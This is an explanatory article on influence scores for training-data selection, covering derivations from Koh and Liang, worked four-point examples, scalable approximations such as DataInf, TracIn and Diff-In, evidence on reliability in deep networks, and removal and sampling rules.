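# Using influence estimates to select or remove training data

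## What an influence score says about a training example

An influence score estimates how much one training example helps or hurts a machine-learning model on data outside its training set. Specifically, it estimates the rate at which the model's loss (its average error) on a set of validation examples changes as that training example gets more weight. Some practitioners use these scores to remove examples that appear harmful, while others use them to select a small subset, hoping that a model trained on it will perform as well as one trained on all the data. The mathematics comes from work in the 1970s and early 1980s, when statisticians worried that a single unusual observation could distort an estimate. It reached a wide machine-learning audience in 2017.

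Training consists of choosing a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A loss function assigns each example a number that grows as the model's prediction for that example gets worse, and training looks for the parameters at which the average of these numbers is lowest. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i at parameters θ. With n training examples, the fitted parameters θ̂ minimise

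(ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)) / n.

Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the training loss. The gradient of an example's loss gives the slope of that loss with respect to each parameter, and moving the parameters slightly against the gradient would lower the example's loss. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero.

### Three data sets

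Selecting data requires three sets of examples. Developers fit the model to the training set. They use the loss on the validation set to determine whether a training example helps or harms the model, and to make choices such as how many examples to drop. The average training loss cannot replace the validation loss because it is flat at the fitted parameters. Slightly changing any example's weight has no first-order effect on it, so every score computed against it would be zero.

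The developer uses the validation examples to choose the training data, so a model trained on the chosen subset may do well on those examples only because the subset fits their chance features. This is called selection overfitting. The developer therefore holds back a separate test set and uses it once, for the final measurement.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used this three-way split in *Less Is Better*. They fitted a logistic regression to the whole training set (the full-data model), used the validation loss to score every training example, and drew a subset according to the scores. They then retrained on the subset to get the subset model, and only then measured the loss on the test set. They note that many earlier studies reused the validation set for this last measurement, which leaves open whether the gain carries over to new data.

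### From retraining to a derivative

The simplest way to learn what a training example contributes is to delete it, retrain the model, and see how the validation loss changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and an influence score estimates the resulting change in loss. Leave-one-out retraining requires one training run per example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used 55,000 images of handwritten digits in one of its checks, so retraining for each image would take 55,000 runs.

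Koh and Liang avoid the retraining by treating an example's weight as something that can vary continuously. Add a small extra weight ε to example i, so that training now minimises

(ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)) / n + ε ℓᵢ(θ).

Setting ε to 1/n has the same effect as adding a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/n has the same effect as deleting the example. The fitted parameters change as ε varies between these values, but the influence score depends only on their rate of change at ε = 0.

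To find that initial motion, write gᵢ for the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂. Write H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around θ̂. Let Δ be the small move from θ̂ to the new minimum. Before the move the average training gradient is zero. The move changes it to about HΔ, because the Hessian is the rate at which the gradient changes, and the extra weight contributes a further εgᵢ. At the new minimum the two must cancel:

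HΔ + εgᵢ ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹gᵢ.

The inverse Hessian converts a training example's gradient into an estimated change in the parameters. A gradient of the same size changes the parameters much more in a direction where the training loss is flat than in one where it curves sharply, because moving in a sharply curved direction would greatly increase the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points.

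What remains is to translate the movement into validation loss. If g_val is the gradient of the average validation loss at θ̂, a move of Δ changes that loss by about g_val · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score of example i:

sᵢ = −g_val · H⁻¹gᵢ.

A positive score means that more weight on the example would raise the validation loss, so the example is, by this estimate, harmful. Deletion corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss when the example goes is −sᵢ/n. (Koh and Liang call the point whose loss they track a test point; in data selection it plays the part of a validation example.)

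Most of this was old by 2017. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the data distribution and studied its first derivative to measure how robust the estimator is to small disturbances in the data. Koh and Liang took the formula for how the parameters move from Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Statisticians of that period worked with small data sets (one of Cook and Weisberg's earlier examples had 24 observations and 10 parameters) and paid close attention to exact solutions. Koh and Liang added a way to compute the scores without writing out the Hessian, which would not fit in memory for a large model.

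The derivation assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point), and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty meets these conditions. Neural networks usually violate them, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out. Their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions, and developers rarely train them to convergence. The standard fixes make the Hessian invertible, but they also shift the score away from the leave-one-out effect. That effect is itself unstable in neural networks, because two training runs on identical data can differ by chance.

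### Four numbers, worked through

As a minimal example, suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss on a data point z is ½(θ − z)², and the training points are 0, 1, 2 and 9. The average training loss is lowest at their mean, so θ̂ = 3. Suppose also that the validation examples have a mean of 1.5.

The gradient of each training point's loss is 3 − z, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the validation loss is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so each score is −1.5 × (3 − z). The table compares the change each score predicts with the actual change from refitting the mean.

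| Training point | Gradient | Influence score | Predicted change in validation loss on removal | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −4.5 | +1.125 | +2.000 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | +0.750 | +1.222 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | +0.375 | +0.556 |
| 9 | −6 | +9 | −2.250 | −1.000 |

All four estimates have the right sign and are in the right order, but their sizes are inaccurate. The predicted gain of 2.25 for the 9 is impossible because the validation loss at θ = 3 is only 1.125 above its lowest possible value.

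*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to two first-order approximations, and the example shows the effect of each separately. The first concerns the parameters. The score predicts that deleting the 9 lowers the mean from 3 to 1.5, but the mean actually falls to 1. The second concerns the loss. The score is calculated as if the validation loss kept falling at its initial slope of 1.5, but the slope flattens as θ approaches 1.5. Moving to exactly 1.5 would have reduced the loss by 1.125, half the predicted reduction, and overshooting to 1 raises it by 0.125.

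The parameter error can be corrected, at least for simple models. Deleting an example removes both its gradient and its curvature from the loss, but the ordinary score accounts only for the gradient. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) gives a formula that uses the Hessian of the remaining examples and bounds the error that is left. For the four points, that Hessian is ¾ instead of 1. Multiplying the deleted point's gradient, which has size 6, by its weight of ¼ and dividing by ¾ gives the exact parameter change of 2.

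Both errors shrink when one example is a small part of the whole. If each of the four points is repeated a thousand times, the scores stay the same, but deleting a single 9 is now a step of 1/4,000. The predicted gain is 0.00225 and the actual gain is about 0.002249. For a test with real data, Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression to the 55,000 digit images, picked an image that it misclassified, and retrained without each of the 500 training images that had the largest scores for that image, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss again matched closely.

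That agreement disappears when all thousand copies of the 9 are removed, which brings back the original discrepancy between a predicted gain of 2.25 and an actual gain of 1.0. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* stresses that adding up individual scores to predict a group's effect is valid only within the first-order approximation. The true effect of retraining also includes interactions among the deleted examples. Data selection nearly always deletes examples in bulk, so this limitation matters more for data selection than the accuracy of any single score.

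### Papers disagree about the sign

Wang and colleagues use the convention above, in which a positive score marks a harmful example. *What Data Benefits My Classifier?* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) reverses the sign by defining the score as the estimated effect of removing the example. A negative score therefore marks harm, and the paper's trimming procedure deletes examples starting with the most negative score. Koh and Liang define the Hessian as a mean over the training examples, but this paper uses a sum, which divides every score by n. Under its definitions, the 9 would score −2.25 for each validation example instead of +9, which is the predicted change on removal.

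*RelatIF* (2020) likewise treats positive scores as helpful and negative ones as harmful. Sindlinger and colleagues also flip the sign, and note the difference from Koh and Liang in a footnote. Koh and Liang sometimes plot the negative of their score, so that the most helpful images have the most positive values. A script that deletes examples with positive scores will delete the most helpful ones first if the scores follow the opposite convention from the one it was written for. Running the four points through the code and checking the sign of the 9 quickly shows which convention the code uses.

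### Why some examples always look harmful

The scores in the table, −4.5, −3, −1.5 and +9, sum to zero because every score is the same vector, −g_val · H⁻¹, times one example's gradient. Their sum is therefore that vector times the sum of the gradients, which is zero at the minimum. Wang and colleagues state in their first lemma that the average influence over the training set is zero.

The lemma needs a qualification when training includes a regulariser, a penalty that discourages large parameters. Adding a penalty of ¼θ² to the four-point problem moves the fit from 3 to 2. The training gradients no longer sum to zero, because their sum now balances the gradient of the penalty. The scores become roughly −0.67, −0.33, 0 and +2.33, which sum to about 1.33. Koh and Liang avoid this by counting the penalty as part of each example's loss, which gives scores of −1, −0.67, −0.33 and +2 and restores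 the zero sum. Software that leaves the penalty out of the individual gradients will report scores whose average is slightly off zero, which can move examples near the threshold to the other side of it.

At an unregularised optimum, some scores are positive unless every score is zero, so even error-free data will usually contain examples that score as harmful. For example, suppose the training points are 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 1.5, and a validation sample from the same source happens to average 1.6. The scores are +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, so the two smallest points look harmful. If the validation sample had averaged 1.4, the signs would have reversed and the two largest points would have looked harmful. In either case, zero-threshold removal, the rule of dropping every example with a positive score, would delete half of this error-free training set.

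The meaning of a zero score depends on how influence is defined. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) proposes a different score, which adds up the reductions in loss that occurred when training used a given example. In the score's idealised form, the scores of all the training examples sum to the total fall in loss over training. A threshold of zero therefore separates examples whose use lowered the loss from examples whose use raised it, whereas the derivative-based score compares each example with the balance the fitted model has already reached among its training examples.

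### Harmful and redundant examples

A harmful example is one whose removal lowers the loss on new data. An influence score is evidence of this harm, though it is an approximation based on a validation sample. It is weaker evidence that anything is wrong with the example itself. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, many of the images that hurt its performance on a particular 7 were correctly labelled 7s that the model treated as very different from it.

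Their hospital example is starker. They trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted, after deleting 20 children who had not been readmitted, out of 24 in the data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test data. For one of those misjudged children, the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patients, and the three who had been readmitted had a strongly harmful influence. Their records were accurate, but they harmed the prediction because the training set no longer resembled the population on which Koh and Liang tested the model.

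Removing a redundant example leaves the fitted model almost unchanged, whereas removing a harmful one is supposed to improve its accuracy. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier's decision boundary, the line that separates its two predicted classes. Deleting a cluster of redundant points leaves the line where it was, while deleting a cluster of harmful points shifts it to a position that does better on the test data. Removing redundant examples therefore saves computation but cannot be expected to improve accuracy.

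A score near zero is often a sign that a training example is redundant. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) show why in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*. For squared error and logistic loss, they prove that an example's influence on a prediction equals the prediction's sensitivity to that example's target value (the answer the model should give) multiplied by the example's residual (the gap between the target and the model's fit). A well-fitted example has a small residual and so a small influence. In the four-point problem, an extra training point at 3 would have a residual of zero and a score of zero, and deleting it would leave the mean at 3.

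A score can also be zero because the validation gradient is zero. This would happen to all four original points if the validation mean were 3 instead of 1.5, yet none of them is redundant. Deleting the 9, for example, would still move the fitted mean from 3 to 1 and raise the validation loss by 2, which the first-order score misses entirely. The size of the predicted parameter movement, H⁻¹gᵢ, is a better guide to redundancy because it does not depend on the validation examples.

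An influence score can understate the effect of deleting an example that the model has nearly memorised. In ordinary linear regression, the exact effect of deleting a point is its influence divided by one minus its leverage, where leverage is the sensitivity of the fit at that point to the point's own target. Geertsema and Geertsema trace this formula to Cook and Weisberg. When a line is fitted to a tight cluster and one distant observation, it passes almost through the distant observation, which therefore has a tiny residual and a small influence score. But the observation's leverage is close to one, so the division gives a large effect, and deleting the observation can move the whole line substantially.

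## Computing the scores and checking them

The formula sᵢ = −g_val · H⁻¹gᵢ appears to require the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹² entries and would fill four terabytes of memory at four bytes each. Reordering the calculation avoids both storing and inverting it. Because the Hessian is symmetric, its inverse can act on the validation gradient instead of on each training gradient, and there is only one averaged validation gradient. The developer solves the linear system

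H t = g_val

once for the vector t, then gets each score from one dot product, sᵢ = −t · gᵢ.

### Solving the system by conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method solves such a system using only products of the Hessian with a vector. To compute a product Hv, move the parameters a tiny distance along v, recompute the average training gradient, and divide its change by that distance. The method lowers the quadratic ½ t·Ht − g_val·t, whose lowest point is the solution, one direction at a time:

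1. Start with t = 0. Set the residual r (the part of g_val that Ht does not yet match) and the search direction d both equal to g_val.
2. Compute Hd and move t along d by (r·r)/(d·Hd), which reaches the lowest point on that line.
3. Recompute the residual, r = g_val − Ht. The next search direction is the new residual plus the old direction times the ratio of the new r·r to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the residual is small compared with g_val.
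5. Compute −t · gᵢ for every training example.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 1, and g_val is (4, 1), so that the solution is (1, 1). The first round gives (1.05, 0.26) and the second gives (1, 1). The flatter direction takes longer, and large differences in curvature can make the method slow. A preconditioner reduces those differences by rescaling the parameters. Wang and colleagues use a weighted mix of the Hessian's diagonal and the identity matrix. (Their printed formula for the diagonal in logistic regression contains the predicted probability minus the label. The second derivative actually contains the predicted probability times one minus itself, which is what code should use.)

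Each round takes about as much computation as one or two gradient calculations over the training set, and computing the scores takes one more pass. Logistic regression requires especially little computation, because an example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. Using logistic regression, Wang and colleagues scored the 60,000 small images of CIFAR-10 in 5.85 seconds on a laptop processor, and 25.8 million advertising click records with a million features in about 311 seconds on a server processor. The CIFAR-10 time doesn't indicate how long scoring would take for a neural network trained on images.

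### What goes wrong in deep networks

Conjugate gradients relies on the loss curving upward in every direction. If the loss curves downward along some direction, the quadratic that the method minimizes has no lowest point, and the method can fail. Computing the inverse Hessian exactly would not help much, because a curvature of −0.5 would still reverse the sign of that direction's contribution to the score, and a curvature of 0.01 would multiply the contribution by 100.

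Stopping training early causes a different error. The remaining training gradient would keep moving the parameters even if the data didn't change, and the score doesn't account for this movement. The scores also no longer sum to zero, so a threshold at zero loses its usual meaning.

The scores also depend on the random seed, because it sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, which both affect the gradients. None of the remedies below deals with all three problems.

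### Damping and approximate Hessians

Damping adds a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, which raises the curvature by λ in every direction. With λ = 1, curvatures of 10, 0.01 and −0.5 become 11, 1.01 and 0.5. The inverse then multiplies the gradient in those directions by about 0.09, 0.99 and 2, instead of 0.1, 100 and −2. The system now has a well-behaved solution, but for a model that is penalized for moving away from its current parameters. Damping therefore understates movement in flat directions, and the Hessian has less effect on the result as λ grows.

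*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) removes negative curvature in another way, by replacing the Hessian with the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient for training example i. The two matrices agree on average when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model's probabilities are correct. They can differ a lot when the model is wrong. In the four-point problem above, the Hessian is 1 while the average squared gradient is 12.5, because the loss assumes noise with a variance of 1 and the points have a variance of 12.5. With one parameter, the replacement shrinks every score by the same factor, but with many parameters it can change the ranking. The new matrix still needs damping when there are more parameters than examples, because it is then flat in some directions.

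Most methods for large networks also treat each layer separately. K-FAC, one of the methods Sindlinger and colleagues tested, further approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full Hessian has 10¹² entries, while K-FAC stores two matrices with a million entries each.

### Scoring only part of the model

Another option is to compute the scores using a simpler model. A developer can run every example through a trained network, keep the numbers from one of its last layers (the example's embedding), and fit a penalised logistic regression to them. The regression's loss is convex, so it can be trained quickly to its minimum, and the result does not depend on the seed once the embeddings are fixed. The scores can be accurate for the regression but still miss an example's main effect on the network, which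 may have been to change the embeddings.

Fine-tuning offers a similar saving. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network's original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each chosen layer, adding their product to the layer's weights. Computing scores over only these matrices requires much smaller gradients. The loss is still not convex, and the scores measure only what the examples contributed during fine-tuning.

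Kwon and colleagues designed DataInf for this setting. The damped formula averages the matrices gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI over the training examples and then inverts the average. DataInf inverts each matrix and then averages the inverses. Each matrix contains only one gradient, so its inverse has a simple closed form, and the solution for a layer becomes

t ≈ (1/λ) [ g_val − (1/n) Σⱼ (g_val · gⱼ) gⱼ / (λ + gⱼ · gⱼ) ].

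This takes one pass over the training gradients and no iterations, but it is inexact because an average of inverses does not equal the inverse of an average. The squared gradients of the four points are 9, 4, 1 and 36. Kwon and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average squared gradient, here 1.25. With λ added, inverting the average gives 0.073 and averaging the inverses gives 0.190, so DataInf's scores would be 2.6 times too large. According to their analysis, the worst-case error in the inverse grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for small adapters.

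DataInf was tested on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, using the smallest adapters and a data set of sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those from the damped formula, compared with 0.50 for plain gradient similarity and 0.45 for LiSSA, an iterative solver that often failed to converge. On a set of question pairs, DataInf computed 4,500 scores in 13 seconds, while the exact calculation took 11,279 seconds. The correlations only compare scores from different formulas, so they don't show how well any of them predicts the result of retraining.

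### Gradient similarity and sums over checkpoints

Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and uses sᵢ = −g_val · gᵢ. This is the first-order change in validation loss from one small training step on example i, divided by the step size. It does not require convexity or finished training, but it ignores how the other examples counteract a change in the parameters. In one test, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten kinds of mathematics problem and checked whether the training examples ranked most helpful for a test problem were of the same kind. With DataInf they were of the same kind 99.9% of the time, compared with 25.8% for gradient similarity.

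TracIn, the method proposed in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, applies the same comparison at several points in training. In practice it takes saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and computes

sᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ g_val(θₜ) · gᵢ(θₜ),

where ηₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t. (The minus sign converts TracIn to the convention used here.) An example that helped early and made no difference later still gets credit, which a score from the final model alone would miss. The sum does not follow the effect of an early step through the rest of training, and gradients from old checkpoints can become stale as the model changes.

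Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, tried to capture more of that history. Their method, Diff-In, considers two training runs that start from the same parameters, one with example i and one without. The gap between the two models starts at zero, so the final gap is the sum of its changes over all the training steps. Diff-In estimates each change from two products: the batch's Hessian times the example's gradient, and the example's Hessian times the batch's gradient. Their sum is the gradient of the dot product of the two gradients. Diff-In then multiplies each estimated change by the validation gradient at that step and adds up the results.

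Diff-In gets the Hessian products from small movements of the parameters, as in conjugate gradients, so it never builds a Hessian. Following every training step would still be too slow, so Tan and colleagues use about five checkpoints and, at each one, replace the sum over earlier steps with a single term from the current step. Their bound on the error does not assume convexity, but it grows roughly with the cube of the number of training steps, so it guarantees little for a long run. They report 16.2 hours to score 12 million image–text pairs, close to TracIn's 15.9. Elsewhere in the paper they give 59 minutes for the same number of pairs, so the comparison with TracIn is more useful than either absolute figure. Their scores are negative for harmful examples, so the sign must be reversed to match the convention used here.

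### Training on the validation set

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) uses the symmetry of the dot product g_val · gᵢ. A small training step on example i lowers the validation loss by about as much as a step of the same size on the validation set lowers the loss on example i. The developer can therefore score all the training examples at once by taking one step on the validation set and measuring each example's loss before and after.

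In the four-point problem, the validation gradient at θ = 3 is 1.5, so a training step on the validation set with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 2.85. The losses on the points 0, 1, 2 and 9 change by −0.439, −0.289, −0.139 and +0.911. Dividing by 0.1 gives −4.39, −2.89, −1.39 and +9.11, which are close to the influence scores of −4.5, −3, −1.5 and +9 because the Hessian is 1 in this problem.

The main version of the method goes as follows:

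1. Draw a small random base set from the pool of possible training examples.
2. Train the model on the base set for one epoch (one pass through the data).
3. Copy the model and train the copy on the validation set for one epoch, at a tenth of the learning rate.
4. Measure the loss of both models on every pool example outside the base set, and record how much the validation training lowered it.
5. Return to the model from step 2, train it for another epoch on the base set, and repeat. Average each example's changes over the epochs.
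6. Select the examples with the highest averages, or fill half of the selection with them and the other half with random examples from the base set.

A high average means the example is helpful, which is the reverse of the convention used here. For text, Jain and colleagues compute the change for each token (a word or piece of a word) and average over the example. They try the raw improvement, its absolute value, and the improvement with any worsening counted as zero. Short texts tend to get extreme averages because they contain few tokens, so they divide the pool into ten groups by length and select equally from each.

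To first order, these scores are gradient similarities summed over checkpoints. Jain and colleagues also analyse a variant that carries the effect of the validation training forward into later epochs on the base set. They prove that its scores approach the classical influence formula if training converges to a strict minimum. This makes sense because training on the base examples in later epochs moves the parameters back, and the inverse Hessian in the formula describes the result. In the instruction-tuning experiments, however, the simpler version usually worked better. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is because the variant's two training runs drift too far apart in a large model.

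In those experiments, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to follow instructions, using three public data sets in five combinations of target and pool. Each pool had 36,864 examples, with 1,024 validation examples and 10,000 test examples from the target data set. They selected between 1,024 and 8,192 examples, kept the number of training steps constant, and averaged ten runs. With 8,192 examples, their selections gave a lower test loss than random ones in all five combinations, though the gain was small when the whole pool came from the target data set. Choosing a good scoring rule often helped as much as doubling the number of selected examples. The method also beat LESS, a 2024 method that compares compressed gradients, in four of the five combinations.

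Jain and colleagues also trained a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa-base, to recognise people's names in text. Their method again improved on random selection, but LESS did not. In both experiments, they filled half of their method's selections with random examples but used only the top-scoring examples for LESS, so some of the difference may come from the mixing. In three of the five instruction-tuning combinations, their method did better with the random half than without it.

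### Are the estimates reliable in deep models?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the effects of retraining. According to *IMU* (2025), a paper on making networks forget training data, the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on a network's architecture, depth, width and regularisation. The estimates often failed to predict what retraining would do.

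Bae, Ng, Lo and colleagues replied in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022) that the estimates measure something different from the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Tan and colleagues list the reasons given in that paper: leave-one-out retraining starts from fresh parameters whereas the influence calculation starts from the trained ones, damping acts as a hidden penalty, and the network has not converged. On this account, the estimate approximates how the trained network would respond to a change in one example's weight if a penalty kept its parameters and predictions close to their current values.

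This explains the mismatch but helps little with data selection. A developer who drops examples and retrains from scratch needs to know how retraining will change the network. An accurate estimate of how the existing network would adjust is useful only if it ranks the examples in roughly the same order as retraining would.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out retraining is a noisy test rather than a broken one. Training on the same data produces a different model for each seed, so predictions should target the whole distribution of models, and removing one example from a large data set barely shifts that distribution. Suppose removing an example changes the average validation loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. Detecting the change at two standard errors would take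 about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. Comparing one run of each would show almost no correlation between the estimated and measured effects, even if the estimates were perfect.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a theoretical defence of the influence formula that does not need a convex loss. They compare it with unrolled differentiation, which computes an example's effect by differentiating through every step of a particular training run. They prove that, under conditions that include convergence to a local minimum, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches that of the influence formula, except for movement in completely flat directions. For generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, the result holds without this exception. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of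 about 90% late in training. This is good evidence that the formula can approximate unrolled differentiation, but it does not compare the formula with retraining. On the same data, they also retrained without a chosen subset, and the resulting distribution of predictions was closer to the one forecast by unrolled differentiation than to the original.

### Recent tests against retraining

Tan and colleagues retrained an image network, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-100 data set. For each method they took the 30 examples with the highest scores, removed them one at a time, and correlated the predicted and actual changes in validation loss. They also removed random groups and calculated the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between the summed scores of each group and the actual effect of removing it. These are the results for models trained with stochastic gradient descent:

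| Method | Correlation, single examples | Rank correlation, random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's influence formula | 0.328 | 0.009 |
| EK-FAC (a refinement of K-FAC) | 0.354 | 0.042 |
| TracIn | not reported | 0.187 |
| SGD-INF (follows every training step) | 0.665 | 0.241 |
| Diff-In | 0.752 | 0.271 |

Methods that follow the course of training did much better in this test. The first column somewhat overstates the performance of all the methods, because each was tested only on its own 30 high-scoring examples. The second column is closer to what data selection requires, and even the best result there is weak. The influence formula had almost no ability to rank the groups.

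In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction. They then checked whether, for test questions that only the model with the full data got right, influence scores linked those answers to the removed sentences. They did the same for facts such as which country a city is the capital of.

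Results varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple word-matching search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%, though many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant, for example because they mentioned the city but not the country. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity the weakest. These tests used a single seed, and they check whether the scores find relevant examples, which is easier than predicting how much the loss will change when those examples are removed.

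### A check before using the scores

The evidence from deep networks is too mixed for a developer to trust scores without testing them on the model in question. The most direct test is to retrain without a few groups of examples and compare the actual change in validation loss with the predicted change. The predicted change for each group is the sum of its examples' scores, multiplied by −1/n. This sum leaves out interactions between examples in the group. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes adding up the curvature-corrected estimates described earlier, called Newton steps, instead of the plain scores.

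Groups should be about as large as the planned removal, which also makes their effects easier to distinguish from noise. In the earlier illustration, a group with ten times the effect of the single example would need about 8 runs on each side instead of 800. Random groups tend to have similar predicted effects, so it helps to include some groups with mostly high scores and some with mostly low ones. The developer trains the full-data model and each reduced model with the same few seeds, averages each model's validation loss over those seeds, and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

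With 20 groups and three seeds, the check takes 63 training runs, which is trivial for logistic regression and often feasible for a small adapter. A smaller model trained on the same data can stand in for a large network, but its scores may behave differently. A low correlation over 20 groups is hard to interpret, because useless scores would still give rank correlations that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A result like Diff-In's 0.27 could therefore easily be chance. With 100 groups, the standard deviation falls to 0.10. Running gradient similarity on the same groups takes almost no extra compute, because the retrained models are already available, and it shows whether the more compute-intensive scores are worth using.

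## Turning scores into a smaller training set

The simplest way to use influence scores is zero-threshold removal, which Wang, Huan and Li proposed for image networks in *Data Dropout* (2018). They train a network on the full training set, add up each example's influence on all the validation examples, drop the examples with a positive total, and retrain the same network from scratch. In the four-point problem, where the points 0, 1, 2 and 9 have scores of −4.5, −3, −1.5 and +9, the rule drops the 9.

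Removing every example with a positive score leaves the developer nothing to tune, but also no control over how much data is removed. Even in error-free data, some examples usually have positive scores, and they can easily make up half of the training set. Chhabra and colleagues add a removal budget. Their procedure removes the most harmful examples first and stops when it reaches the budget or runs out of harmful examples. They tested budgets of up to 5% of the training data. A developer can choose the budget by retraining with a few different budgets and comparing the validation losses.

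A few validation examples with large gradients can dominate a training example's total score. Suppose a training example scores +100 on one validation example and −1 on each of 50 others. Its total is +50, so a rule that removes every example with a total above zero drops it, although it helps with 50 of the 51. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) guards against this by also ranking the training examples separately for each validation question and averaging the ranks. The procedure drops an example only if its score and average rank each pass a cutoff, so the developer has to set two cutoffs.

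### Keeping examples by chance

Under zero-threshold removal, an example with a score just above zero goes and one just below zero stays, even if the difference between them is noise. Probabilistic sampling replaces this sharp cut with a keep probability that falls as the score rises. Wang and colleagues give two formulas. Linear sampling keeps example i with probability

πᵢ = max(0, min(1, −αsᵢ)),

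and sigmoid sampling keeps it with probability

πᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(αsᵢ / (s_max − s_min))),

where s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores. In both formulas the developer chooses the steepness, α.

The scores in the four-point problem have a range of 13.5. With a steepness of 4, the exponent for the point with a score of 9 is 4 × 9 / 13.5 = 2.67, which gives a keep probability of about 0.06. The table shows how each rule treats the four points.

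| Rule | What the developer chooses | Keep 0 (score −4.5) | Keep 1 (−3) | Keep 2 (−1.5) | Keep 9 (+9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-threshold removal | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trimming | Budget (here one example) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear sampling | Steepness (here 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Sigmoid sampling | Steepness (here 4) | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Sigmoid sampling | Steepness (here 1) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

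Linear sampling never keeps a harmful example, and with a low steepness it also drops many helpful ones. Above a steepness of about 0.67, it would always keep all three helpful points, making it identical to zero-threshold removal. The right steepness depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between papers by a factor of n. Linear sampling also can't produce a large subset when many examples are harmful. Wang and colleagues note this problem for subsets of 90% or more, and add randomly chosen harmful examples to reach the target size. If half of a training set is harmful, a subset containing 95% of the data must include at least 90% of the harmful examples.

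Sigmoid sampling divides by the range of the scores, so their units don't matter, but a single extreme score can change the keep probabilities of other examples. In a larger data set with a top score of 135 and a lowest of −4.5, an example with a score of 9 would have a keep probability of 0.44 at a steepness of 4, instead of 0.06.

The sigmoid formula doesn't set the size of the subset either. A score of zero always gives a keep probability πᵢ of 0.5, so about half of the data is kept when most scores are close to zero. To keep more, a developer can subtract a constant from the exponent, or draw examples one at a time, with probability proportional to πᵢ, until the subset reaches the desired size. Each round of sampling gives a different subset, and Wang and colleagues averaged their results over ten rounds.

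### Why a subset could beat the full data

The full-data model minimises the training loss, so there is usually some way of reweighting the training examples that would lower the validation loss. Wang and colleagues turn this into a general argument for dropping examples with high scores. If εᵢ is the change in example i's weight, the predicted change in validation loss is

ε₁s₁ + ε₂s₂ + … + εₙsₙ.

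Since the scores average zero, this sum equals n times the covariance between the weight changes and the scores. The predicted validation loss therefore falls whenever the weight changes and scores are negatively correlated. Dropping an example changes its weight by −1/n and keeping it leaves its weight unchanged, so any rule that keeps low-scoring examples more often than high-scoring ones produces a negative correlation on average.

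The four-point problem shows how far off this prediction can be. For sigmoid sampling with a steepness of 1, the formula predicts that the validation loss will fall by 0.51 on average. The actual change, averaged over all the non-empty subsets that the rule could draw, is a rise of 1.09. Some draws keep only the 9, or the 9 and one other point, and the loss then rises sharply. If each point is repeated a thousand times, random variation between draws almost disappears and the loss falls by about 0.78. With a steepness of 4, the predicted fall is 1.50, and the actual fall is 0.65 with four points and 1.07 with four thousand.

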